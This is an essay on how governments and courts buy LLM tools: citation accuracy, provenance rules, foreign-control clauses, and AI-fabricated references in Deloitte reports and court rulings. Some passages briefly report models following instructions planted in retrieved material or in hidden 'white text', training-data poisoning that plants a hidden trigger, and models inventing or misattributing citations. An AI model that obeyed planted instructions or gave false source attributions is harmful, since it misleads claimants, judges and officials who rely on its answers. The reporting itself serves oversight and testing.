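| Record | A perfect example | What the buyer still doesn't know |
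|---|---|---|
| Answer provenance | An assistant links every sentence about a benefit to the paragraph of the rules that supports it | Which company's model wrote the answer; whether a letter that reuses the text came from AI |
| Content provenance | A picture carries a signed record of the AI tool that made it and the date | What the tool learned from; whether the caption beneath the picture is true |
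| System provenance | A university publishes a model's weights, code and training data | Which document, if any, supports a particular answer; whether a given essay came from the model |

A contract that asks only for "provenance" lets the supplier hand over whichever record is cheapest to produce.

### How an assistant produces a citation

A chatbot that answers only from its training does not consult any documents, so it can hallucinate a reference as easily as a person's birthday. It can attribute a book that does not exist to a real scholar and a real publisher. Lawyers have filed court documents citing cases that chatbots invented in this way.

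Retrieval prevents most inventions of this sort. The supplier splits the agency's documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, labels them and adds them to the model's prompt. The model writes an answer with these labels after its sentences, and the software turns the labels into links.

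The link is real because the software supplied it, but the model wrote the sentence, and nothing in this process checks the sentence against the page. Suppose a benefits page reads "You can appeal within 30 days, or 90 days if you were in hospital." An assistant that writes "You have 90 days to appeal" and links to that page has cited an official, relevant source for a statement that is wrong for anyone who was not in hospital and could cause them to miss their deadline.

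A model can also answer from memory and then attach a passage that fits. Wallat and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), estimated that up to 57% of one model's citations were added this way. This does little harm to a reader who only wants to confirm the claim, provided the cited page supports it. It matters more to the agency, because the assistant may keep giving the old answer after the agency corrects its page.

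### Source requirements in the US rules

Vought's memo M-26-04 mentions citations only in its enhanced list, where agencies may ask about product features that show sources. The memo does not require anyone to buy these features or switch them on.

GSA's March draft was much stronger. It required a system that retrieved documents to provide "complete source attribution including direct links and relevant excerpts", and to make this information available in the output or audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen. The excerpts are more valuable than the links because few people will open a link and search a long page. A claimant who saw the benefits page's sentence beside the answer would notice the hospital condition immediately. An excerpt also preserves what the page contained on the day of the answer.

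The March wording covers links and excerpts on the screen, but the final clause requires only retrieval sources in the summary of recorded steps, which the supplier must make available through a documented API (a connection for other software), as Zava notes. A supplier could plausibly satisfy this with a list of document titles that no claimant ever sees. An agency that wants links and excerpts on the screen should copy the March wording into its own order.

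BSA, a software industry group, went further and asked GSA to exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases from the clause. That would have been a mistake, because retrieval is the part of an LLM product that gives readers sources to check.

### How often citations support the claim

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) sets out the two basic measures of citation quality and applies them to four search chatbots. Human raters found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they followed, and that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Answers that raters found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so a buyer who judges a demonstration by how well the answers read may pick the less reliable product.

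A contract needs to measure both citation accuracy and the share of factual sentences that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer has ten factual sentences, eight of them have a citation, and six of those citations support the sentence. Its citation accuracy is 6/8, or 75%, but only 60% of its factual sentences have support. If the contract sets a target for citation accuracy alone, the supplier can reach it by citing only the sentences that are easy to support.

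*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tests whether the sources that models cite in medical answers support their statements. A grading model checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from answers to 800 questions, and it agreed with the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

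The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same set of news questions in 14 languages, and graded about 3,000 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing.

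The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies treat their journalism, and they tested free consumer versions in mid-2025. All four companies have since replaced the models, so buyers should not use these percentages to predict how current products will perform. The differences between products are more informative. All four assistants could search the web, but they varied enormously in how well they attributed what they found, so a specification requiring "web search with citations" would not have separated the best from the worst.

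Research agents, which read dozens of pages and write a long report, have the same problem, and they are the tools a consultant in a hurry is most likely to use. *DeepTRACE* (2025), by Venkit and colleagues, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across the systems it audited.

An agency can measure citation support with the same test questions it uses for accuracy. Graders open each link, find the cited passage and record whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This is slow, but it requires less expertise than judging whether the answer is correct, because graders only have to compare two pieces of text.

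### Marking content as AI-made

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The duty also covers systems that are not high-risk, such as an ordinary benefits assistant. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed earlier that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December.

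Organisations that use the systems have separate duties to disclose deepfakes and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The two main ways to mark content are metadata, a signed record attached to the file, and a watermark in the content itself. A screenshot removes the metadata. To watermark text, the developer uses a secret key to favour some words over others whenever several would do, and a detector with the key counts how often the favoured words appear. Short answers contain too few choices for the count to be reliable, and rewriting the text weakens the signal. The first draft of the European Commission's code of practice, published in December 2025, therefore asked suppliers to combine methods. The code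 is voluntary, but suppliers can use it to show that they comply with Article 50.

Neither M-26-04 nor GSA's March draft requires suppliers to mark AI output. This gap matters less for reliability than it might appear, because a mark does not distinguish a correct answer from an invented one. Marking is mainly useful for showing readers which text is worth checking, and it works only if the mark is still there when they read the text. An official who retypes a chatbot's sentence into a report removes the metadata and probably the watermark.

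A developer that adds marking to comply with Article 50 may also have to report it to the US government. M-26-04's enhanced list includes any changes made to comply with another government's rules. GSA's June draft, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quoted, required 30 days' notice of any such change to the LLM. The coalition objected to a related requirement to certify whether an LLM had foreign compliance settings, again arguing that contractors rarely have that information.

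### Where the training data came from

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that suppliers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Suppliers' data management must cover how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. It must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's accuracy requirement.

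The EU model clauses turn similar duties into contract terms, so a public buyer can require them earlier and for systems outside the high-risk categories.

Knowing where training data came from helps a buyer decide where to test. If a supplier trained a system for spotting suspicious benefit claims on records from three large cities, the agency should draw extra test cases from rural offices. This information is less useful for LLMs. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't describe that model's training data. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary could confirm that a model was trained on much of the internet, but not whether the training data included last year's benefit rates.

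### Foreign control and open models

US rules on system provenance are mostly about nationality. GSA's March draft banned foreign AI outright, including any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, this would have excluded many American products, because most of them contain open-source code written by people all over the world.

The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of LLMs that met several criteria, listed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A US-incorporated company had to develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government could have the power to compel disclosure of government data, and no company under an adversary government's control could develop or operate the core components. Incidental foreign parts, such as open-source code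 and published research, were acceptable if they introduced no security risk or foreign control.

BSA wanted GSA to drop the foreign-based limits on open-source components entirely. Will reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA's final clause keeps requirements on origin and foreign control but makes exceptions to the duty to pass them down to subcontractors. The exceptions depend on how much of a model is public. The definitions below come from Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and the examples are illustrative.

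| Category | What is public | Example | Must foreign-control terms pass down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code, and the training, validation and testing data | Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle | No |
| Open-weight model | Weights, but not the training code and data | Meta's Llama; the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 | Yes |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, change and share | vLLM, a program for running models | No |

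The distinction makes sense, since outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering, while the weights alone are numbers that nobody can read. In practice the difference may be small. If an American contractor downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them in Virginia, DeepSeek handles no government data and so is not a subcontractor. The terms would apply to a company that hosts the model for the contractor, and the contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause.

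M-26-04 exempts models under free open-source licences but advises agencies to perform due diligence before using them.

### Does national origin predict reliability?

The best official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. The American models did better on most of the 19 benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

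That is strong evidence against those three models but weak evidence about foreign models in general, because all three came from one company. An agency could have found most of these faults by testing, without knowing the developer's nationality. A nationality test would also miss bad products from companies incorporated in the US, such as Grok, which posted praise of Hitler.

The case for an origin rule is stronger for faults that ordinary tests are likely to miss. CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and found severe vulnerabilities in 19% of the results. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. A benchmark for coding assistants would have no reason to mention Tibet, so it would probably miss this problem. CrowdStrike did not show that the increase was deliberate, and it may be a side effect of training the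 model to follow Chinese political rules, but the buyer would get less secure code in either case.

GSA was evidently worried about hidden changes of this sort. When it published the June draft, it asked whether the clause adequately covered foreign control where changes to an LLM "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" (quoted by Crowell & Moring).

An outsider can influence a model without owning the company that makes it. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made a model produce gibberish. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Anyone in any country can put 250 documents on the web, and finding them would be extremely difficult even in the published training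 data of a fully open model.

Outsiders can also influence an assistant's answers through the sources it retrieves. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots, most of them American, repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33% of its tests. A later study in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, found a rate of 5%, with the problem arising mainly on obscure topics that reliable outlets had not covered. The rate depends on which questions the tester picks. In both studies, a restricted list of sources would have given protection that the developer's nationality did not.

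An agency can reasonably use a model's origin to judge who might be able to alter it secretly, and how much the agency would mind. It should not treat an American label as evidence that the model's answers are right.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book that did not exist. Other references were made up, as was a quotation from a court judgment.

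The department put a corrected version online on 3 October. It had 127 references instead of 141 and, for the first time, disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte returned the last instalment of its fee, nearly A$98,000. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

That defence is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Rudge pointed out, the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. This suggests that the original claim was not based on any particular source. If so, the claim came first and the search for support began after someone complained, much as a model attaches a citation to an answer from memory.

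A similar case emerged in November 2025, when *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health workforce plan for which the Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of research citations.

Of the three records, only answer provenance would have exposed these errors. A label could have shown that AI wrote part of the Australian report, and the department could have known that GPT-4o came from an American company, but neither fact would have cast doubt on a specific footnote.

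Australia already had contract wording for this situation. Its Digital Transformation Agency publishes voluntary model clauses, including a set for suppliers that use AI while providing a service. These let the buyer require suppliers to notify it of that use and get its approval. A revised government AI policy, in force since 15 December 2025, gives agencies more duties to assess and track their own uses of AI. Neither measure binds a consultant unless the department writes suitable terms into the contract.

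### A similar report under the GSA clause

GSA's March draft would have covered a consultant's own use of AI because, as Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explained, it applied to contractors who used AI tools internally while performing a contract. Within 30 days of the award, those contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used. The draft's rule on links and excerpts would have applied to those systems too.

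The June draft exempted LLM functions that were "incidental" to the purchase. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement thought the word too vague. It asked GSA to clearly exclude AI tools that staff use to produce a professional services deliverable, if the contract does not require an AI product or specify an AI tool. It argued that licences, data rules and duties for subcontractors were disproportionate when a consultant only uses an LLM for drafting or research. It also pointed out that the draft's logging rule could require every employee to log every chatbot use.

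GSA largely agreed, and its final clause normally exempts a contractor's internal use of LLMs. Will adds that the exemption applies only if the contractor doesn't deliver the tools to the government or give it access to them, and the contracting officer hasn't identified them as covered. M-26-04 doesn't fill the gap, because it applies to LLMs that an agency procures, not to those a contractor uses to write a report the agency ordered.

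Suppose a US agency pays a consultancy for a policy review, and the consultancy's staff draft it with the firm's own chatbot subscription. The GSA clause gives the agency no right to learn that they used AI, see the retrieval sources or test the model. If the review contains 14 invented references, the agency has to rely on the contract's other requirements for the work.

The Australian case differs because, according to Deloitte's disclosure, the department had licensed the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. If a US agency bought such a tool, the purchase would normally carry the GSA clause, so the agency could ask for the recorded retrieval sources. A consultancy can avoid this scrutiny by using its own tool.

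The coalition was right that a consultant should not have to grant the government a licence to its chatbot, but an agency can still ask about the sources of a text it is paying for. The report contract can require this without mentioning AI. For every reference, the consultant would supply a link or copy and the passage relied on, and name a person who has read it. These requirements would catch an invented source whether it came from a model or a person.

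The agency would still need to check, but it could check a sample. If 14 of the Deloitte report's original 141 references were invented, a reader who looked up 26 at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This would take perhaps a day, and the contract was worth A$440,000.

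## How court systems set standards for AI

An invented reference can do more damage in a court order than in a consultant's report, because the parties have to obey the order. In June 2025 the Court of Appeals in the US state of Georgia threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, probably with AI, and the judge had signed it.

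### Why courts are unusual buyers

An agency that gives a claimant the wrong deadline can correct it by letter, but a court's mistake stands until the judge or a higher court changes it, and the losing party may not be able to afford an appeal. In common-law countries, a higher court's statement of the law also binds lower courts, so one error can decide later cases between other people.

Courts also have to give reasons for their decisions. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* explains that reasons allow the parties, appeal courts and the public to scrutinise a decision. This limits which products a court can sensibly buy. A judge can read a relevant case found by a tool and explain why it matters, but cannot give a bare prediction that the claimant has a 72% chance of winning as a reason, however accurate the prediction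 is.

Judicial independence complicates the purchase of AI for courts. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice and its courts agency supply much of the judges' technology, and the ministry is often a party to cases. Suppliers can also be parties to cases. Microsoft, whose Copilot Chat English judges can use, is a defendant in American lawsuits over AI training data. There is no evidence that a court's chatbot favours its maker, but a court could easily check by giving it pairs of disputes that differ only in the company's name.

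The independence of courts also affects which rules apply to them. OMB's memos bind executive branch agencies, not federal courts, although courts can buy through GSA contracts that may contain the GSA clause. When a member of the House of Lords asked in December 2025 about safeguards for AI in English courts, the minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the "independent judiciary have their own procedures and policies" (Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025)).

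### Rules for users and rules for purchases

Most of those procedures and policies govern how judges and staff behave. They cover confidentiality, checking and disclosure, and apply in much the same way to a product the court has bought and to a free website. Purchasing rules instead specify what a product or contract must contain. Of five prominent texts, only Brazil's sets detailed purchasing rules that bind courts.

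| Text | Accuracy | Auditability | Provenance | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | The judge verifies; courts periodically assess high-risk systems; no threshold | Logs, model versions, audits | Suppliers provide up-to-date references "whenever available" | Binding conditions for LLM contracts |
| US federal courts, interim guidance, July 2025 | Users should verify all output | Not covered in the official summary | Users should consider disclosing AI use | Suggestions |
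| California, Rule 10.430, September 2025 | Users take "reasonable steps" to verify | None | Label for public works that consist entirely of AI output | Each court may allow or ban specific tools |
| England and Wales, guidance of October 2025 and statement of October 2026 | The judge verifies every output | A steering group reviews new products | No general duty to disclose | Approved tools only |
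| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | A general principle | A general principle | Transparency principle | Voluntary advice |

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts on 31 July 2025 but never published it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It also contains "general, non-technical suggestions" on procurement, so it is unlikely to set a firm accuracy requirement. A task force is working on more permanent guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, put the task force's output at 30 recommendations by September 2026, with more expected over the following year.

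The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require staff, and judges doing administrative work, to take reasonable steps to verify AI material. Under a separate standard, judges deciding cases only "should" take those steps. The difference probably reflects respect for judicial independence, but it makes the duty to verify weaker for rulings than for lower-stakes work, such as a clerk's leaflet.

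The disclosure rule is also narrow. It covers only works whose final version consists entirely of AI output, so a staff member who rewrites one sentence can omit the label. A model policy that California Courts announced earlier called for disclosure when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a public work.

UNESCO published guidelines for the use of AI in courts in 2025. They contain 15 principles, including auditability and human oversight, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's page *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. The guidelines advise institutions and individual judges but aren't binding on either. UNESCO (2024) justified the project with a survey of people working in justice systems, in which 44% already used tools such as ChatGPT for work and only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

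It therefore made sense to write rules for users first, and judicial bodies are still writing them. In October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines to help federally appointed judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*).

### Brazil's conditions for suppliers

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees the administration of nearly all the country's courts. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts 12 months to make existing AI projects comply with it.

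Article 20 sets the conditions for buying LLMs. The supplier must commit to Brazilian law and to the resolution itself, keep court information confidential and prove that its security is up to date. Its system must offer documentation and current references. A separate article requires contracts with technology companies to allow termination if the company disobeys a Brazilian court. (In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for ignoring its orders, so the drafters had a recent example.)

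Other provisions help auditors. A court's electronic case system must show on its main screen which AI models it uses and their versions. The court must update this list at least once a year and whenever a model changes significantly. If trade secrets prevent a court from depositing a system's code in the national register, the court must instead list the system's LLMs, databases and other components, with their versions and suppliers. Recording versions is a good way to deal with models being replaced under the same name, and suppliers don't have to disclose anything sensitive.

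The logging rules are less satisfactory. The court's system must automatically record when a judge uses generative AI to help draft a ruling, but Article 20 also requires products either to offer deletion of the question history or not to store it. A court that chooses deletion can prove that AI contributed to a ruling but not what it contributed. Confidentiality is a good reason to keep the history away from the supplier, but the court could keep its own encrypted copy.

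The resolution has no error threshold either. Courts must report "adverse events" to a national committee within 72 hours, but it defines these as incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or service. An invented case that a judge notices and deletes probably doesn't count, so the committee may never learn how often this happens.

Judges can also avoid Article 20 by subscribing to a commercial AI tool themselves if their court provides none tailored to judicial work. They must take training, protect confidential data and tell the court. The committee can restrict or ban a product it considers unsafe.

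### What approved-tool lists test for

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits judges and staff to a formal list of generative AI products that the court system has approved, which includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat. US federal guidance encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use "locally approved" tools. In a survey of 443 judges and staff in state and local courts, 70% said their court prohibited AI tools and 17% said it used generative AI (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts*).

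The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, moved England and Wales to approved tools. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the required features include data storage in the UK, business-grade data protection and disabled web access. These three features concern security rather than accuracy.

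Disabling web access makes invented cases more likely, because a chatbot that can reach neither the web nor a legal database has to cite from memory. The restriction is sensible when the judge supplies the text. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026)). The chatbot isn't always right, but Birss knows his judgments well enough to reject bad suggestions.

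In England, pilots of AI for tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies tested how reliable the output was and how much checking it needed. A steering group must also assess the legal, operational and security issues before any new product goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The judiciary could set a purchasing standard by publishing the error rates from its pilots and requiring new products to match them.

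The Council of Europe advises courts to prefer customised, secure tools to generic ones. This is reasonable for protecting confidentiality, but customised tools are not always more accurate, so courts should test both.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Point 8 of Annex III to the AI Act covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to concrete facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Suppliers of these systems must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy.

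The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative support that doesn't affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments. Article 6 also exempts systems that do not materially influence a decision's outcome, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished or prepare for a later human assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

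Brazil uses some of this wording in its risk classes but classifies the most important tasks differently. Some of the AI Act entries below are judgment calls.

| Court use | EU AI Act | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names from judgments | Not high-risk | Low risk |
| Transcribing a hearing | Probably not high-risk | Low risk, with human review |
| Summarising a case file | Depends on its influence on the decision | Low risk, with human supervision |
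| Finding precedents on a disputed point | Probably high-risk | Low risk, if a person still assesses the case |
| Drafting reasons that apply the law to the facts | High-risk | Low risk, if the judge gives the instructions and settles the text |
| Weighing the evidence | High-risk | High-risk |

Brazil bans courts from using private or external LLMs for high-risk tasks, but allows them to buy one to draft rulings, which it does not class as high-risk. Courts must log how high-risk systems operate so that they can assess their accuracy, but this duty does not apply to an LLM bought to draft rulings.

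Preparatory tasks are harder to classify than the EU AI Act's examples suggest. According to InternetUA, people without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the US Ninth Circuit last year, many of them handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn them into readable text. Under the Act this would look like a narrow procedural task, but if the software reads 17 March as 11 March, a late appeal may appear to be on time, or the reverse. A court should therefore set an accuracy requirement for transcription even when the Act does not.

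Classification also depends on what the supplier intends the product for. A general office chatbot does not become high-risk just because a judge pastes a witness statement into it. A supplier could avoid the high-risk classification by excluding judicial use in its terms while still selling licences to a courts ministry. The ministry can prevent this by listing the judicial tasks in the specification, so that any supplier that bids has to accept them as the intended purpose.

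### How accurate legal research tools are

The best-known test of AI legal research tools is now mostly of historical interest because suppliers have since replaced the models. For *Hallucination-Free?*, which first appeared in 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 questions to commercial tools that retrieve documents from legal databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. Some questions deliberately contained false premises, so the figures probably overstate the error rate in ordinary use.

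In October 2025 Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and practising lawyers. Each answered about 200 questions on US law, and the lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT and the specialist products each scored around 80% for accuracy, and the lawyers 71%. The specialist products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT for citing proper authority.

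That same month, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) told English judges that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The guidance also notes that chatbots' answers about the law rely heavily on American material, so good results on US questions don't disprove that assessment. But it applies to every judge and every legal question, and the judiciary has since run its own pilots, which should provide better evidence for the next version.

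The most informative result from 2026 comes from *Reliability by Design*, in which Dantart compared 12 LLMs on 75 legal tasks in three set-ups. Experts graded the 2,700 answers without knowing their source. Models answering without retrieved documents gave false citations more than 30% of the time. Basic retrieval reduced this greatly, but models still cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. A more elaborate system, which re-ranked the documents and checked its own answers, brought the rate below 0.2%. The paper is partly an argument for that design, so a court should want someone else to repeat the test before relying on the figure. Even so, the results differed so much between set-ups that a contract should specify the set-up as well as the model.

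*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. The students were free to check the output, which suggests that checking did not make up for the difference between the tools.

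These tests are poor substitutes for a court's own tests. They mostly cover private practice, and companies can decline to take part. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, was in the October 2025 comparison, and Thomson Reuters at first refused the Stanford team access to the Westlaw tool. A court, by contrast, can make the right to test a tool a condition of buying it.

### Rulings and filings with AI errors

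Two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, in an opinion that contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Lawyers in another shareholder case had already cited the opinion. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education, in an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

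Both judges explained the errors to the Senate Judiciary Committee in October. An intern had used ChatGPT on the New Jersey opinion, against the policy of Neals's chambers, and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the Mississippi order. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reported that both drafts went out before the usual review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff must attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

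False citations from lawyers and litigants are much more common. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on AI-invented material. The database held about 490 cases in October 2025 and passed 1,200 in the spring of 2026. If that pace has continued, the total is now above 2,000. The true number of such filings must be higher, because the database includes only those that a court noticed and wrote about.

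Purchasing standards for courts do not cover filings that lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, since they choose their own tools. These filings give judges more to check. English judges are told to watch for unfamiliar citations, American spelling and "white text", which is hidden instructions in a document that software can read but a person cannot.

### The judge's duty to verify

There are good arguments that courts may not need a purchasing standard. If the judge has to verify every output, as the English position statement requires, an inaccurate tool should only waste time. Responsibility stays with a named person, whose decision the parties can appeal. The duty to verify also covers tools that no court bought, such as the ChatGPT and Perplexity accounts behind the two withdrawn rulings. A purchasing standard would not have prevented either ruling, except perhaps by giving the intern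 and the clerk something better to use. Judges have also always relied on research by clerks, and nobody requires clerks to have a certified error rate.

The duty to check every source against the official text also protects judges' independence. If a ministry decided which tools were reliable on the law, it could influence what judges read. Judges who check the sources themselves depend less on the ministry's choice.

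The argument is weak because it assumes that checking takes no time and catches every error. Suppose a tool saves a clerk an hour by writing a research memo with 20 citations. If the clerk needs four minutes to find and read each source in a separate database, checking takes 80 minutes and the tool has made the work slower. If the product shows the supporting passage beside each sentence and each check takes one minute, the clerk still saves 40 minutes. People under time pressure will be tempted to skip the 80-minute check, so the contract partly determines whether they carry out their duty to check.

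People also miss errors, especially in fluent text. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers followed wrong chatbot suggestions even on easy questions. Suppose 10% of the memo's 20 citations are wrong and the clerk catches 80% of the errors:

20 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.4 errors per memo

With a tool that gets 1% of citations wrong, the 20-citation memo contains on average 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 errors before anyone checks it, and 0.04 after fairly careful checking. Staff may well become less careful as a tool improves, but in this example, even if they stopped checking entirely, the memo would contain half as many errors as one produced with the worse tool and checked fairly carefully.

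Some errors are almost impossible to catch by checking the output, because they consist of something missing.

| Error | How the judge could find it | What the contract can require |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look it up | Links to a maintained legal database |
| Real case that does not support the claim | Read the passage | The passage beside the claim |
| Case that a higher court has since overruled | Check its later history | A warning and the date of the last update |
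| Leading case missing from the results | Repeat the research | A test on questions with known authorities |
| Fact missing from a summary | Read the whole file | A test on closed case files |
| Hidden instruction in a party's document | Inspect the file's hidden text | A test with planted instructions |

The English guidance deals with facts missing from a summary by requiring judges to read the underlying documents anyway. That is the right rule for evidence, though it loses much of the time a summary could save. It does not help with a missing precedent, because the judge has no document to read. The comparison with clerks also fails here, because different clerks miss different cases, while the trial judge and the appeal judges may all miss the same one if every court in a country uses the same research tool.

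A supplier has little reason to fix faults in its AI system if the judge bears all the responsibility for them. The supplier can correct a faulty case summary for every court at once, but until it does, each judge who relies on the summary has to discover the fault separately. Unless the contract ties payment or renewal to test results, the supplier is paid the same amount whether or not it fixes the fault.

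Courts need both a duty to verify and a purchasing standard. They can keep the standard short by concentrating on errors that judges are unlikely to notice. They are well placed to write the tests because they hold closed files for which experienced judges have already identified the important facts and authorities. They should choose cases decided after the model's training ended and keep them out of reach of its search tools, because otherwise the product may repeat the published judgment. A panel of judges should choose the cases and grade the answers, so that the ministry can run the purchase without deciding what counts as a correct statement of the law.

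## How much bargaining power governments have over AI developers

A purchasing standard improves a product only if the supplier would rather meet it than lose the customer. Advocates tend to assume that AI companies would comply, because governments buy so much. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) quotes Gary Peters, a US senator, who told a 2023 hearing that federal agencies had bought over half of their AI tools from commercial vendors.

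Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, were mainly concerned with who makes the decisions. They argued that an agency buying a machine-learning system may be buying policy along with the software. In one of their examples, described in The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the state seems to have let the vendor decide how a system used in criminal sentencing should account for gender. They wanted agencies to reason openly about such choices, as administrative law requires for other policies.

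*To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, came closer to claiming that buyers can change what companies build. It described procurement as a possible "critical regulatory lever" that researchers and policymakers had overlooked.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument for the lever is:

1. The developer wants the sale.
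2. The requirement is definite enough to test.
3. The buyer detects failures and punishes them.
4. The improvement spreads to the developer's other customers.
5. Direct regulation would achieve less.

The argument also needs a premise that its advocates rarely state:

6. The buyer wants reliability.

A purchasing standard can still be worthwhile if some of these assumptions are wrong. If the improvement doesn't spread to the ordinary version, people who use that version gain nothing, but the government may still get a better product. If regulation would achieve more, a standard may still be worth having until a law takes effect. But the standard does nothing if the developer doesn't want the sale or the buyer doesn't want reliability.

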